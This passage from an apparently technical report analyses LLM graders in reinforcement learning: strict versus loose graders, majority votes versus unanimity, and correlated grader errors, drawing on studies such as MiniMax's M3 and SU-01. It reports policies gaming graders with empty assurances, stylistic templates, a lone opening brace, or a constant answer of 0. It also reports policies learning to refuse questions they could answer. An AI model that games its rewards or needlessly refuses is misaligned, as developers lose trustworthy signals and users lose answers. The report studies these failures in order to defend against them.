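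Still, more mixed groups are not always better. Suppose 95% of a policy's answers are right. The made-up strict grader would pass 67% of all the answers, and nearly all groups would be mixed again. But 85% of the answers it rejected would be right, so most of the new differences between grades would be noise. A strict grader restores a useful signal only if the answers the loose grader passes differ in quality, as complete proofs differ from proofs with gaps.

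### Ways to make a grader stricter

Changing the instructions is the cheapest way. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, compared three prompts for grading proofs:

- **General Summary** asks the grader to check each step and stop at the first error, with no rule about gaps.
- **OPC** tells the grader to accept a proof that would earn at least five points out of seven, even with a small slip that is easy to repair.
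- **GIMO** accepts a proof "only if every step is rigorously justified" and forbids the grader to fill gaps itself.

GPT-OSS-120B graded 204 recent competition proofs with two different prompts. With the General Summary prompt, it accepted 95% of the correct proofs (recall), but only 42% of the proofs it accepted were correct (precision). With the GIMO prompt, precision rose to 94% but recall fell to 45%.

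A second set of 429 proofs allows a comparison with the formula for random errors. The last two columns below are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy that Mahdavi and colleagues report. Each verdict is the majority of five gradings.

| Method (GPT-OSS-120B) | Accepted proofs that are correct | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Summary | 68% | 67% | 9% | 0.58 |
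| OPC | 74% | 79% | 8% | 0.71 |
| OPC with a rubric | 80% | 80% | 6% | 0.74 |
| Every step must pass | 89% | 36% | 1% | 0.35 |
| GIMO | 95% | 26% | 0.4% | 0.26 |

GIMO almost eliminated false passes, but its J is about a third of OPC's. If errors were random, a policy would learn roughly a third as fast from GIMO as from OPC. On 19 hard problems with numerical answers, GIMO accepted only 2% of the solutions that reached the right number, compared with 50% for OPC. Some of the rejected solutions may have had faulty reasoning, but a policy that started training on such problems with GIMO as its grader would get almost no reward.

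Graders can also be set to intermediate levels of strictness. In the exam experiment of Habibullah and colleagues, the model glm-4-32b marked 9.43 points below the human graders with the "strict" preamble, 2.34 points below them with the "exacting" one, and almost the same as them with the "rigorous" one.

Reference solutions and rubrics can make a grader more accurate as well as stricter. Adding a rubric to the OPC prompt cut a smaller grader's (Qwen3-30B-A3B) false passes on the 429 proofs from about 40% to 15%, but raised its false rejections from 9% to 15%. On the 204 proofs, the rubric made little difference to either grader. Mahdavi and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems. It passed seven of them, and neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five gradings fixed this.

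**Thresholds** work for graders that give a score or a probability. Yue and Vance raised the minimum probability a grader needed to accept an answer. To make the Qwen3.5-9B grader accept only 35% of answers, they had to reject every answer it rated less than 98% likely to be correct.

**Combining several verdicts** can also make a grader stricter. The "every step must pass" method splits a proof into steps, grades each one and rejects the proof if any step fails. Errors add up across steps, so a grader that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps passes a correct 20-step proof only 36% of the time.

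After a developer trains a grader with reinforcement learning, rewriting its instructions may no longer change its strictness much. Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B this way to make it a better judge of proofs. Before training, it accepted wrong proofs far more often with the OPC prompt than with the GIMO prompt. Afterwards, the two prompts gave similar results.

### MiniMax's M3 grader

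The M3 grader of MiniMax is a strict grader that a company built after being hacked. During training of the earlier M2 model, the share of proofs with a high training score and a low independent score had nearly tripled. For M3, the company made it the top priority to suppress false passes, ahead of average accuracy and even at the price of more false rejections. Each proof goes through four layers:

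1. **Rule checks.** Code looks for obvious faults, such as excessive length or raw reasoning left in the answer. A proof with such a fault gets zero, and the grader never sees it.
2. **Rewriting.** A model converts the proof into a standard format, so that headings and stock openings have less influence on the score.
3. **Three gradings.** Three differently configured graders score the proof from 0 to 1. The configurations draw on two models and two modes. In one mode the grader has a marking scheme, and in the other it has to look for errors without one.
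4. **Lowest score.** The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward, so scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 earn 0.3.

Each layer addresses a different weakness. Rewriting removes the stylistic features that M2 had learned, though the rewriting model might repair a gap and hide it from the graders. The mode without a marking scheme makes it harder to earn reward by echoing the scheme's wording. Taking the lowest score means that a flawed answer earns a high reward only if all three graders score it highly. Gupta and Joshi report that answers on which graders disagreed were mostly wrong, which supports rejecting such answers, at least where that pattern holds.

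MiniMax also discards a group of proofs if their scores are nearly equal, because small differences are likely to be noise. This matters with numerical scores because, when training divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71 affect the policy exactly as strongly as scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* offers some outside support for the claim that a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well it works in training. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with a reference panel more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but Qwen3 8B scored 0.37 on HealthBench after training with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader and 0.46 after training with Grok. With the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as the grader, it scored 0.45. The experiment doesn't separate false passes from false rejections, so it isn't evidence that false passes matter more.

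*JURY-RL* (2026) checks the policy's most common answer with Lean and attributes stable training mainly to the high precision of this check. But Lean's verdicts don't depend on how persuasive a proof sounds, so the result may not apply to a strict LLM grader.

M3 exceeded the human gold-medal threshold on the problems of two olympiads. That result can't be credited to the grader alone, because MiniMax also trained separate models to find and repair errors, merged them into M3, and let the merged model search through many proofs. MiniMax also introduced the four layers together, so we can't tell which were necessary.

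MiniMax used this grader without a loose first stage, which counts against the idea that a policy always needs one. However, M3's reward was strict only in that the grader rarely gave a flawed proof full marks. It could still give a partly correct proof partial credit, so a group with no complete proof could have useful differences in score. A grader can give an incomplete proof 0.4 because it noticed the gap, or 1 because it missed it. The 0.4 gives a weak policy something to learn from without rewarding a concealed gap as highly as a complete proof. M3's training suggests that a developer may be able to combine partial credit with few false passes, which would leave less reason to change graders.

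### Good work that a strict grader rejects

Yue and Vance's experiments show most clearly how much harm false rejections can do. The table shows results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, for policies trained with the Qwen3.5-9B grader at three thresholds. A score of 100 means every answer is right, and "I don't know" counts as 50. The last two columns show how often the policy declined to name the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia, even though it knew the capital before training.

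| Training | Qwen, score | Llama, score | Qwen, known capitals refused | Llama, known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Default threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Accepts 50% of answers | 70.4 | 74.3 | 15% | 88% |
| Accepts 35% of answers | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |

(The Qwen score for the 50% threshold leaves out one run of six, in which the policy ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.)

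Moderate strictness helped Qwen, which was often wrong to begin with, but hurt Llama, which was usually right. This fits the earlier calculation, in which false rejections do more harm as the policy improves. A strict grader could therefore do harm late in training, when the policy should be most accurate.

The refusals came from very few examples. Llama had correctly named twelve capitals of former states in the training questions, and the strictest setting rejected eleven of those answers. To check that these twelve answers caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied one grader's rejections at a milder threshold and changed only its verdicts on the twelve. Llama refused 5% of new questions about such capitals when all twelve answers passed and 90% when all twelve failed.

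The policy could still name the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused. Strictness was only partly responsible for the refusals. An answer key with enough random rejections to produce the same overall rate of "I don't know" led Llama to refuse about half of these capitals, while four LLM graders at their strictest setting led it to refuse 89–98%. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal that the policy had stopped answering most questions in one category.

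This result qualifies the earlier finding that policies can usually work around a systematic false rejection. A policy can switch to another layout if the grader rejects the first, but a question about a capital has no other correct answer, and the policy could safely say "I don't know" instead. Yue and Vance didn't establish whether the same thing happens with longer answers. A policy that writes proofs usually can't decline, but it might abandon a valid method that the strict grader tends to reject.

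Widespread false rejections can do even more damage. On another set of questions, 37–39% of right answers were rejected because their wording didn't match the answer key. Four of six Qwen runs ended with a policy that said "I don't know" to every question. When Yue and Vance forced these policies to answer, the policies got 4% of questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

The proposed remedy takes little work. Before training, the developer has the strict grader judge a sample of answers that are known to be right, or that the policy gives consistently, and counts the rejections for each type of question. In a two-stage scheme, the developer would do this just before switching to the strict grader.

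### Slower training and a loss of signal

Strict instructions don't necessarily take more compute. Mahdavi and colleagues' gradings with GIMO used about as many tokens as those with OPC. Grading each proof several times does take more compute. At five votes per proof, a batch of 1,024 proofs, as in QED-Nano, would need 5,120 gradings per step. MiniMax says its pipeline noticeably slowed training.

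The policy can also lose much of its signal as soon as the grader changes. Suppose a policy writes correct proofs 30% of the time, and the developer switches from OPC to GIMO with the error rates in the table above:

| | OPC | GIMO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proofs that pass | 29% | 8% |
| Groups of eight with mixed grades | 94% | 49% |
| Passing proofs that are wrong | 19% | 3% |

About half of the groups would no longer provide any training signal, but the remaining passes would be much more reliable. The real loss would probably be larger, because the calculation assumes all problems are equally hard. The strict grader might pass nothing on the hardest ones.

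A gradual change could soften the loss. Chen and colleagues phased in their hard criteria by using the reward

(1 − λ) × score on easy criteria + λ × score on hard criteria

and raising λ over time. A developer could mix the verdicts of a loose and a strict grader in the same way. Groups in which every proof fails the strict grader would then still have some differences in reward. The drawback is that the loose grader's false passes would keep paying, at a falling rate, until λ reached 1.

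The training score also drops when a stricter grader takes over, even if the policy is no worse. The drop does no harm because GRPO subtracts the group's average, but scores from before and after the switch can't be compared. The developer needs a fixed measure, such as a reference panel, to know whether the policy is improving.

### What could trigger the switch

A fixed schedule, such as Motwani and colleagues' new criterion every 100 steps, is simple, but it can tighten the grader much too early or too late. Sun and colleagues' partial reward kept helping for about 100 steps, whereas models were exploiting most of Haosen Wang's graders within 25.

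The first sign of hacking isn't necessarily the best moment either. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the false-pass rate crossed 30% before the policy's accuracy in training peaked. But the later gains may not have been worth much, because in the four pairings he checked, the policy had mostly learned to give its usual best answer more consistently.

Lyu and colleagues' exposure test might warn a developer of exploitation, because it predicts which exploit will come first and when exploitation will begin. In all nine later runs where they had named the right exploit, exploitation began within the predicted window. The developer could plan to end the loose stage before that window, then repeat the test with the strict grader on the current policy. Each test takes about 4,000 sampled answers, or 5% of the number in one of their training runs.

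Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside grader. At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sampled ten answers to each question. They then measured how likely the same policy was to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

If a token has a probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.48 without it, it contributes ln(0.48/0.60), or −0.22. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it.

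In each of four runs, the gap tracked the reference panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the two weak graders, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while the graders' own scores kept rising almost to the end. Training could therefore switch to a stricter grader when the gap stops improving. But any two curves that rise and then level off will be strongly correlated, and all four runs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

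MiniMax's dashboard tracks other possible triggers for making the grader stricter, such as longer responses or more frequent stock phrases, though a developer would want to confirm them with an independent score.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, used an LLM to make this decision. After each training step, one model checks the policy's answers for signs of hacking, with access to the correct answers where they exist. Another reads a summary of these findings along with records from earlier steps, then chooses whether to revise the rubric to block a shortcut, raise the standard because the policy has mastered the current one, or leave the rubric mostly as it is. Over training, the edits shifted from correcting failures to raising standards.

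With one rubric shared by all questions, the trained model scored 35.6 on HealthBench, compared with 31.2 for a method with fixed rubrics and 33.0 for the best competing method. The edits changed what the rubric covered as well as how demanding it was, so the gain can't be attributed to strictness. The reported margins of error come from testing one trained model several times, and a second training run might differ by more than these margins.

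A more direct rule would be to time the switch by the strict grader's own grades. Before the switch, the developer could have it grade a sample of each batch without using the results as reward. With groups of eight answers, the developer could switch once the strict grader passes about 8% of answers, because about half the groups would then have mixed grades. Switching much earlier would leave the policy with little to learn from, and waiting much longer would give it more time to exploit the loose grader. If the strict grader began rejecting a larger share of the answers the loose grader passes, that would be a reason to switch sooner. This rule comes from the arithmetic of mixed groups, not from an experiment, and it would fail if the policy had found a way to fool both graders.

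## What does a majority vote of graders add?

In the strict stage of the proposed scheme, a majority vote of several gradings decides whether each answer passes. Voting removes errors that vary from one grading to the next, but errors that most of the gradings share remain and can get slightly worse.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each of three gradings errs with probability e, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two gradings err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

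chance that the majority is wrong = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

If each of three independent gradings passes a wrong answer 20% of the time, a majority vote passes it 10.4% of the time. Requiring all three gradings to pass the answer lowers that to 0.8%, but a right answer then fails if even one grading rejects it.

The table applies several rules to a grader with 20% false passes and 10% false rejections. J is again 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The last column is for an exploit that has a 70% chance of passing each grading.

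| Rule | Wrong answers that pass | Right answers that fail | J | Exploit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grading | 20% | 10% | 0.70 | 70% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 0.87 | 78% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.72 | 34% |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 0.9% | 0.93 | 84% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 8.1% | 0.91 | 53% |
| All five | 0.03% | 41.0% | 0.59 | 17% |

A majority vote works very well against random errors because it reduces both false passes and false rejections. But it passes the exploit more often than a single grading does, and five votes pass it more often than three. A majority vote moves every pass rate away from 50%, so an answer that wrongly passes a single grading more than half the time passes the vote even more often.

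This also makes it more rewarding to improve an exploit. If a policy raises an exploit's pass rate on a single grading from 40% to 60%, its pass rate under a majority vote of three rises from 35% to 65%. If all three must agree, it rises from 6% to 22%.

A majority vote can also hurt good work. If a strict grader passes a sound but unusual proof only 40% of the time, a majority of five passes it 32% of the time. Voting makes verdicts more consistent even when they are wrong, so the strictness in the proposed scheme has to come from the grading instructions.

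A majority vote mostly removes random errors, which training already tolerates. Plesner and colleagues found that a policy lost less than a percentage point when random reversals had cut J to 0.6. Raising J from 0.70 to 0.87 would therefore mostly make learning faster, and it would take three times as much grading.

### Repeated gradings by one model

The table assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. If a grader passes any wrong answer one time in five, a majority of three votes cuts its false passes from 20 to about 10 per 100 wrong answers. But voting changes nothing if the grader passes the same 20 every time. GPT-4o was close to this second case in Su's experiment, where it almost always repeated its grades.

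The proof grader that Kong and colleagues built for their benchmark also usually gives the same verdict when it grades a proof again. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on expert annotations, had it grade each proof eight times, and accepted a proof only if it passed every time. On 94 held-out proofs, this rule raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%.

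If the eight gradings had been independent, with the same starting error rates, requiring all eight to accept a proof would have rejected practically every invalid proof and accepted only 19% of the valid ones. The real grader mostly made the same mistakes each time, so requiring unanimity caught fewer invalid proofs but also rejected very few additional valid ones, and J rose from 0.58 to 0.64.

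*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with rejecting a proof if any grading finds a flaw. On 300 olympiad proofs with human grades, adding more gradings changed the results of majority voting very little but kept improving performance under the other rule.

They explain that any one grading is unlikely to find an error in a proof. Suppose a grader notices a subtle gap 30% of the time. A majority of five then rejects the proof only 16% of the time, because the gradings that miss the gap usually outnumber those that find it. If one objection is enough, five gradings reject the proof 83% of the time. The exploit column of the table shows the same effect.

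They also tested a version in which the checks differ. The model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error, so it makes at most seven checks. With GPT-5-mini, the share of flawed proofs rejected rose from about 68% (calculated from the other reported figures) to 84%, and the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 86%. The rise in rejections was twice what Kong and colleagues got from eight identical checks. The two studies used different models and proofs, so the comparison only suggests that varying how much of the proof each check covers makes the errors less alike.

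Whether the extra rejections are mistakes depends on the grader. Huang, Tang and colleagues read a sample of objections to proofs that the human markers had passed:

| Grader | Serious error that the markers missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Many of the strong models' apparent false rejections were correct, while nearly all of the small model's were real mistakes. The samples are small, and the team was judging its own method. But training needs thousands of gradings per step, which pushes developers towards small graders, whose lone rejections deserve the least trust.

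Requiring more than a majority but less than unanimity limits the influence of one bad objection. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes a grader that samples five analyses of a proof and accepts the proof if at least four find it valid. In the table of random errors, requiring four of five gives a J almost as high as a majority of five does, with about an eighth as many false passes.

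### Do different models make different mistakes?

Grades from different models should share fewer errors than repeated grades from one model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent different models' judgments are. Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each pair was the most common answer among 100 people.

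For every two models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Here k is the number of graders. Three graders with this correlation are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, five to 1.95 and nine to 2.18. This number can't exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, however many graders a developer adds.

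The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the nine models had erred independently, with the same individual error rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with the 0.02% expected if errors were independent. Unanimous approval, whether under the unanimity rule or from a reference panel, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

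Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors, which was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Having the models reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy, or by statistical estimates of its error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose errors were independent.

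Some of these "errors" are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. The nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a test of choosing the better of two answers. Proof grading could be different, since two graders may look for errors in different places.

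*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a case where a second model did help. In a search for a solution to an open math problem, a Gemini grader approved three of twelve attempts, calling one "mathematically rigorous, complete". A GPT grader rejected all three. With only the Gemini grader, the system would have reported a solution three times. The paper credits the disagreement between the models rather than the requirement of unanimity, since any rule that required more than one approval would have blocked these attempts.

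Graders can also differ widely in how often they pass empty answers. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, a lone opening brace passed one grader on 63% of problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 69%, and xVerify on no more than 0.4%. If their verdicts were independent, a majority vote of these three would still pass the brace about 44% of the time, while a unanimity rule would almost never pass it, because a single resistant grader can block an exploit under unanimity but a majority of three requires two. Lyu and colleagues trained policies only against single graders, so the estimates for combined graders are calculated rather than measured.

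### Majority or unanimity?

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) compared the two rules on 1,000 olympiad proofs with human grades. Three inexpensive models graded each proof with access to a reference solution. Grayzel chose them partly because their biases offset each other, as Gemma tends to give too much credit and DeepSeek too little. J and the shares of wrong proofs accepted are calculated from the reported figures.

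| Grader or rule | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are correct | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.2% | 10% | 81.5% | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 18% | 71.6% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.3% | 28% | 64.0% | 0.68 |
| Majority of the three | 91.2% | 16% | 74.4% | 0.75 |
| All three | 77.7% | 7% | 85.5% | 0.71 |

The majority vote accepted more wrong proofs than DeepSeek did alone, because the two looser models could outvote it. When graders have different standards, a majority vote is roughly as strict as the middle grader, whereas requiring every grader to accept a proof is at least as strict as using the strictest grader alone. Adding looser models to a strict grader and taking a majority vote could therefore make the grading less strict.

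The majority vote has a slightly higher J than unanimity, so it would be the better reward if errors were random. Unanimity agreed with the human verdicts slightly more often (87.9% against 86.3%) because about two thirds of the proofs were wrong, but that difference is within the margin of error.

These three models also shared errors. If they had erred independently, unanimity would have accepted about 0.5% of the wrong proofs, not 7%, and only 69% of the correct ones. As with Kong and colleagues' grader, correlation reduced both the benefit of unanimity and its drawback.

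Grayzel noticed the advantages of unanimity only while analysing the results, and so checked them on 600 proofs not used in that exploration. Unanimity tied with the other combinations in agreement with the human graders, contrary to the prediction that it would agree best. It was still better at avoiding false passes, as 86.1% of the proofs it accepted were correct, compared with 77.6% for the majority. In repeated runs on 200 proofs, its agreement with the human graders also varied less than that of the single models.

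These results come from grading a fixed set of proofs, none of them written by a policy trained to pass the graders. During training, the choice between a majority vote and unanimity depends on which grading errors will grow. A majority vote gives a stronger signal while errors are random. Unanimity gives better protection once the policy has found something that gets past most gradings but not all. Taking the lowest of several scores, as MiniMax does, is the equivalent of unanimity for numerical grades.

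Requiring unanimity can also take less compute than a vote. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* uses two graders in sequence to produce GRPO rewards. The first outputs a single token, which takes little compute. Only the proofs it accepts go to the second, which writes an analysis, and both have to accept. The second grader can correct the first one's false passes but not its false rejections, because it doesn't receive rejected proofs.

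### Training against several graders at once

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested whether using several graders would stop a policy from hacking its reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without the answer key. The grader, which was at first the policy itself, read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the grader gave to "Yes".

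This initially raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a run that used the answer key. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four graders: the policy itself and fixed Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. This smoothed the reward curve, as expected from averaging out noise. Accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward rose, because the policy found templates that most of the graders rewarded.

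The experiment averaged the logarithms of the graders' probabilities, which gives a dissenting grader more influence than a majority vote does. Suppose three graders put the probability of "Yes" at 0.9 and the fourth at 0.01. A majority vote would pass the answer, but its average reward is −1.23, lower than the −0.51 for an answer that all four rate at 0.6. A majority vote of the same four graders would therefore probably not have prevented the collapse. The graders were small, and one of them was changing along with the policy, so a stronger panel might have lasted longer. Showing the graders the correct answer on 1% of prompts prevented the collapse.

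A vote could become less reliable as the policy learns to write persuasive mistakes. In Zhou's experiment, the policy learned to fool three outside models that never supplied its reward. If those models had voted independently, a majority vote would have passed 66% of the wrong answers before training and 86% afterwards. Requiring a unanimous vote would have passed 21% before training and 40% afterwards.

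### Doubts that a whole jury shares

A majority vote can also repeat its members' false rejections. Training with single strict graders had caused refusals on questions about the capitals of former states, and Yue and Vance tested whether a jury would prevent them. The jury had five models and accepted an answer if at least three of them did. Yue and Vance set the models' thresholds so that the jury accepted 35% of the untrained policy's answers, which made it as strict as the strictest single graders.

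| Grader at the 35% setting | Qwen, known capitals refused | Llama, known capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Four single graders | 53–82% | 89–98% |
| Majority of five | 85% | 95% |

The jury did no better than its members because they tended to reject the same correct answers. When one grader rejected a correct answer in this dataset, at least two of three other graders also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. The jury rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about former states for the Qwen policy and ten of the twelve for the Llama policy.

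The graders' doubts also came only partly from ignorance. On a different set of questions, one grader could itself answer between two thirds and four fifths of the questions on which it rejected a right answer, but it was not certain enough to meet the threshold.

Part of the damage comes from the threshold, whoever does the grading. If a share ρ of the policy's answers is right and the grader accepts only a share A of all answers, it has to reject at least

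1 − A/ρ

of the right ones. About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any grader that accepts 35% of them must reject at least 58% of the right answers. Voting can't change this minimum, although it can change which right answers are among the rejected ones.

The jury was nevertheless better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would rank the right one higher 96% of the time for Qwen's answers and 90% for Llama's, compared with 90–94% and 82–87% for the single graders.

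A developer could use this extra accuracy to make the jury less strict. Yue and Vance loosened the jury until it passed as many wrong answers as single graders did when they accepted half of all answers. It then rejected 16% of Qwen's right answers and 30% of Llama's, compared with 26–29% and 41–43% for the single graders. It also rejected two and four of the twelve answers about former states, while the single graders rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance did not train a policy with the looser jury, but it would probably do much less damage because it rejects so few of the twelve. Policies trained with single graders that rejected two or fewer lost at most 12% of the capitals they knew.

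### Agreement among the policy's own answers

Some methods use a majority vote without a grader. The policy answers a question many times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the answers that match it. A vote of graders instead rewards an answer for passing most of its gradings.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, sampled 16 answers per question and gave a reward of 1 to those that matched the most common one. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps because it had learned to answer 0 to everything. In one case it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer and received the full reward.

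A model that always gives the same answer is guaranteed perfect agreement. Every answer in a group then gets the same reward, so GRPO has no differences to learn from and can't correct the behavior. Of the models that Rahman and colleagues tested, only one, which had extra training in mathematics, stayed stable with this reward.

Yue and Vance got a much better result by taking the vote once, before training. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key throughout training. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across six combinations of policy and dataset, the trained policies scored on average within 0.2 points (out of 100) of policies trained with the real answer key. They refused to answer only 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals they had known, and none of the 18 runs collapsed.

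With a fixed key, answering 0 to every question earns reward only on questions where the untrained policy usually answered 0. That probably explains much of the difference between the two results, although Yue and Vance also trained for only 120 steps and penalised drift from the starting model much more heavily.

A fixed vote still repeats the policy's confident mistakes. On one dataset, Qwen's most common answer was right only half the time, even when 29 of 32 samples agreed on it. The policy learned to answer almost every question, and it scored 3.4 points lower than with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples instead of 20 closed the gap, but a developer needs some questions with known answers to find that threshold.

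## How have training runs that changed graders between stages turned out?

Searches of research papers since June 2025 and of the wider web found no training run that began with a loose LLM grader and then switched to a strict majority vote. A company may have tried this without publishing the result. Several published runs included part of the scheme, and their models improved. But the developers usually changed other things along with the grader, so it is hard to tell how much the grader change contributed.

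### SU-01: from checking answers to judging proofs

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, trained a model called SU-01 to solve olympiad problems in mathematics and physics. They started from a 30-billion-parameter model that was good at finding answers but often failed to prove them. They fine-tuned it on 338,000 examples from a larger model, including solutions, checks of those solutions and corrections. Reinforcement learning followed in two stages:

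| | Coarse stage | Refined stage |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 96 | 104 |
| Problems | 8,967 with checkable answers | Also 16,287 proofs and open-ended problems |
| What earns a reward of 1 | A correct final answer | A complete, rigorous solution |
| Grader | Two rule-based checks, then GPT-OSS-120B for unresolved cases | DeepSeekMath-V2, except for physics |
| Additions | None | Repair tasks and replay of rare successes |

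The coarse stage is loose about reasoning, since a solution with a serious gap passes if its final answer is right. But it gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so it doesn't help a weak policy in the way the proposed scheme's loose stage is meant to. Li and colleagues avoided uninformative groups by removing problems that were too hard or too easy for the model. In the refined stage, DeepSeekMath-V2, the proof-grading model from Shao and colleagues, gives each solution a single verdict of 0 or 1, with no majority vote.

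Before a response reaches the proof grader, a program checks it for stray formatting markers, unbalanced markers around the model's reasoning, and severe repetition. If the program finds any of these, it replaces the response with a harmless fallback answer. This stops the policy from earning reward by confusing the grader with malformed text, but it does not catch a well-written proof with a hidden gap.

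About a fifth of the training prompts are repair tasks, in which the policy must find and fix the errors in a failed solution. The training program takes these failed solutions from groups in which fewer than half of the solutions pass.

Replay is used for problems that the policy rarely solves. If exactly one of eight solutions passes, the program stores it and later trains the policy on it again. It drops the problem once at least four of eight new solutions pass. Li and colleagues argue that replay is safer with a proof grader than with an answer check, because a right answer can be a lucky guess. They acknowledge that the proof grader also makes mistakes. Those mistakes matter most on hard problems. Suppose the policy solves a problem 1% of the time and the grader has the same error rates as the made-up strict grader (2% false passes and 30% false rejections). About 74% of the passing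 solutions would then be wrong, and replay would reinforce the same wrong solution more than once.

The table gives the scores after each stage. AnswerBench checks final answers, while IMO-ProofBench has an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade whole proofs.

| Stage completed | AnswerBench | IMO-ProofBench, basic | IMO-ProofBench, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
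| Coarse | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| Refined | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |

The coarse stage improved the proofs considerably, even though its reward depended only on final answers. The model showed no sign of learning to neglect its reasoning under the looser standard, perhaps because fine-tuning had already taught it to write careful proofs.

After the switch, only the score on advanced proofs rose much, as one would expect if training with the proof grader produced a kind of rigour that answer checks can't. But the advanced part of the benchmark has only 30 problems, worth seven points each, and the gain was 27 points, or about four complete solutions. Li and colleagues also didn't continue the coarse stage for another 104 steps for comparison, or train a model with the proof grader from the beginning. Some or all of the gain could therefore have come from the new problems, the repair tasks, the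 replay or simply the extra training.

Their only ablation (a test that changes one part of the method) varied the order of the fine-tuning examples, in a trial with other data. The model scored 55.8 on AnswerBench when each pass through the data started with the examples least familiar to it, 39.5 with a random order and 24.3 with the most familiar first. But the model was imitating examples, and no grader was involved.

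Three olympiad gold medallists marked the finished model's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 US olympiad, and the lowest of their three marks counted. The model scored 35 out of 42 on each, with full marks on ten of the twelve problems, so human experts, and not just an LLM, accepted most of its proofs. However, the model had repeatedly checked and revised these solutions before submitting them, and the medallists didn't mark the coarse-stage model, so their marks don't show whether the proof grader reduced hidden errors.

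### ExpRL: partial credit first, then correct answers only

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the loose first stage, because it used an LLM to reward partial progress. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems that the model had failed in all of 64 attempts. Rewarding only correct answers would teach the model very little at first, because even if its true success rate on such a problem were 1%, a group of ten answers would contain a correct one only about 10% of the time.

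Training had two stages:

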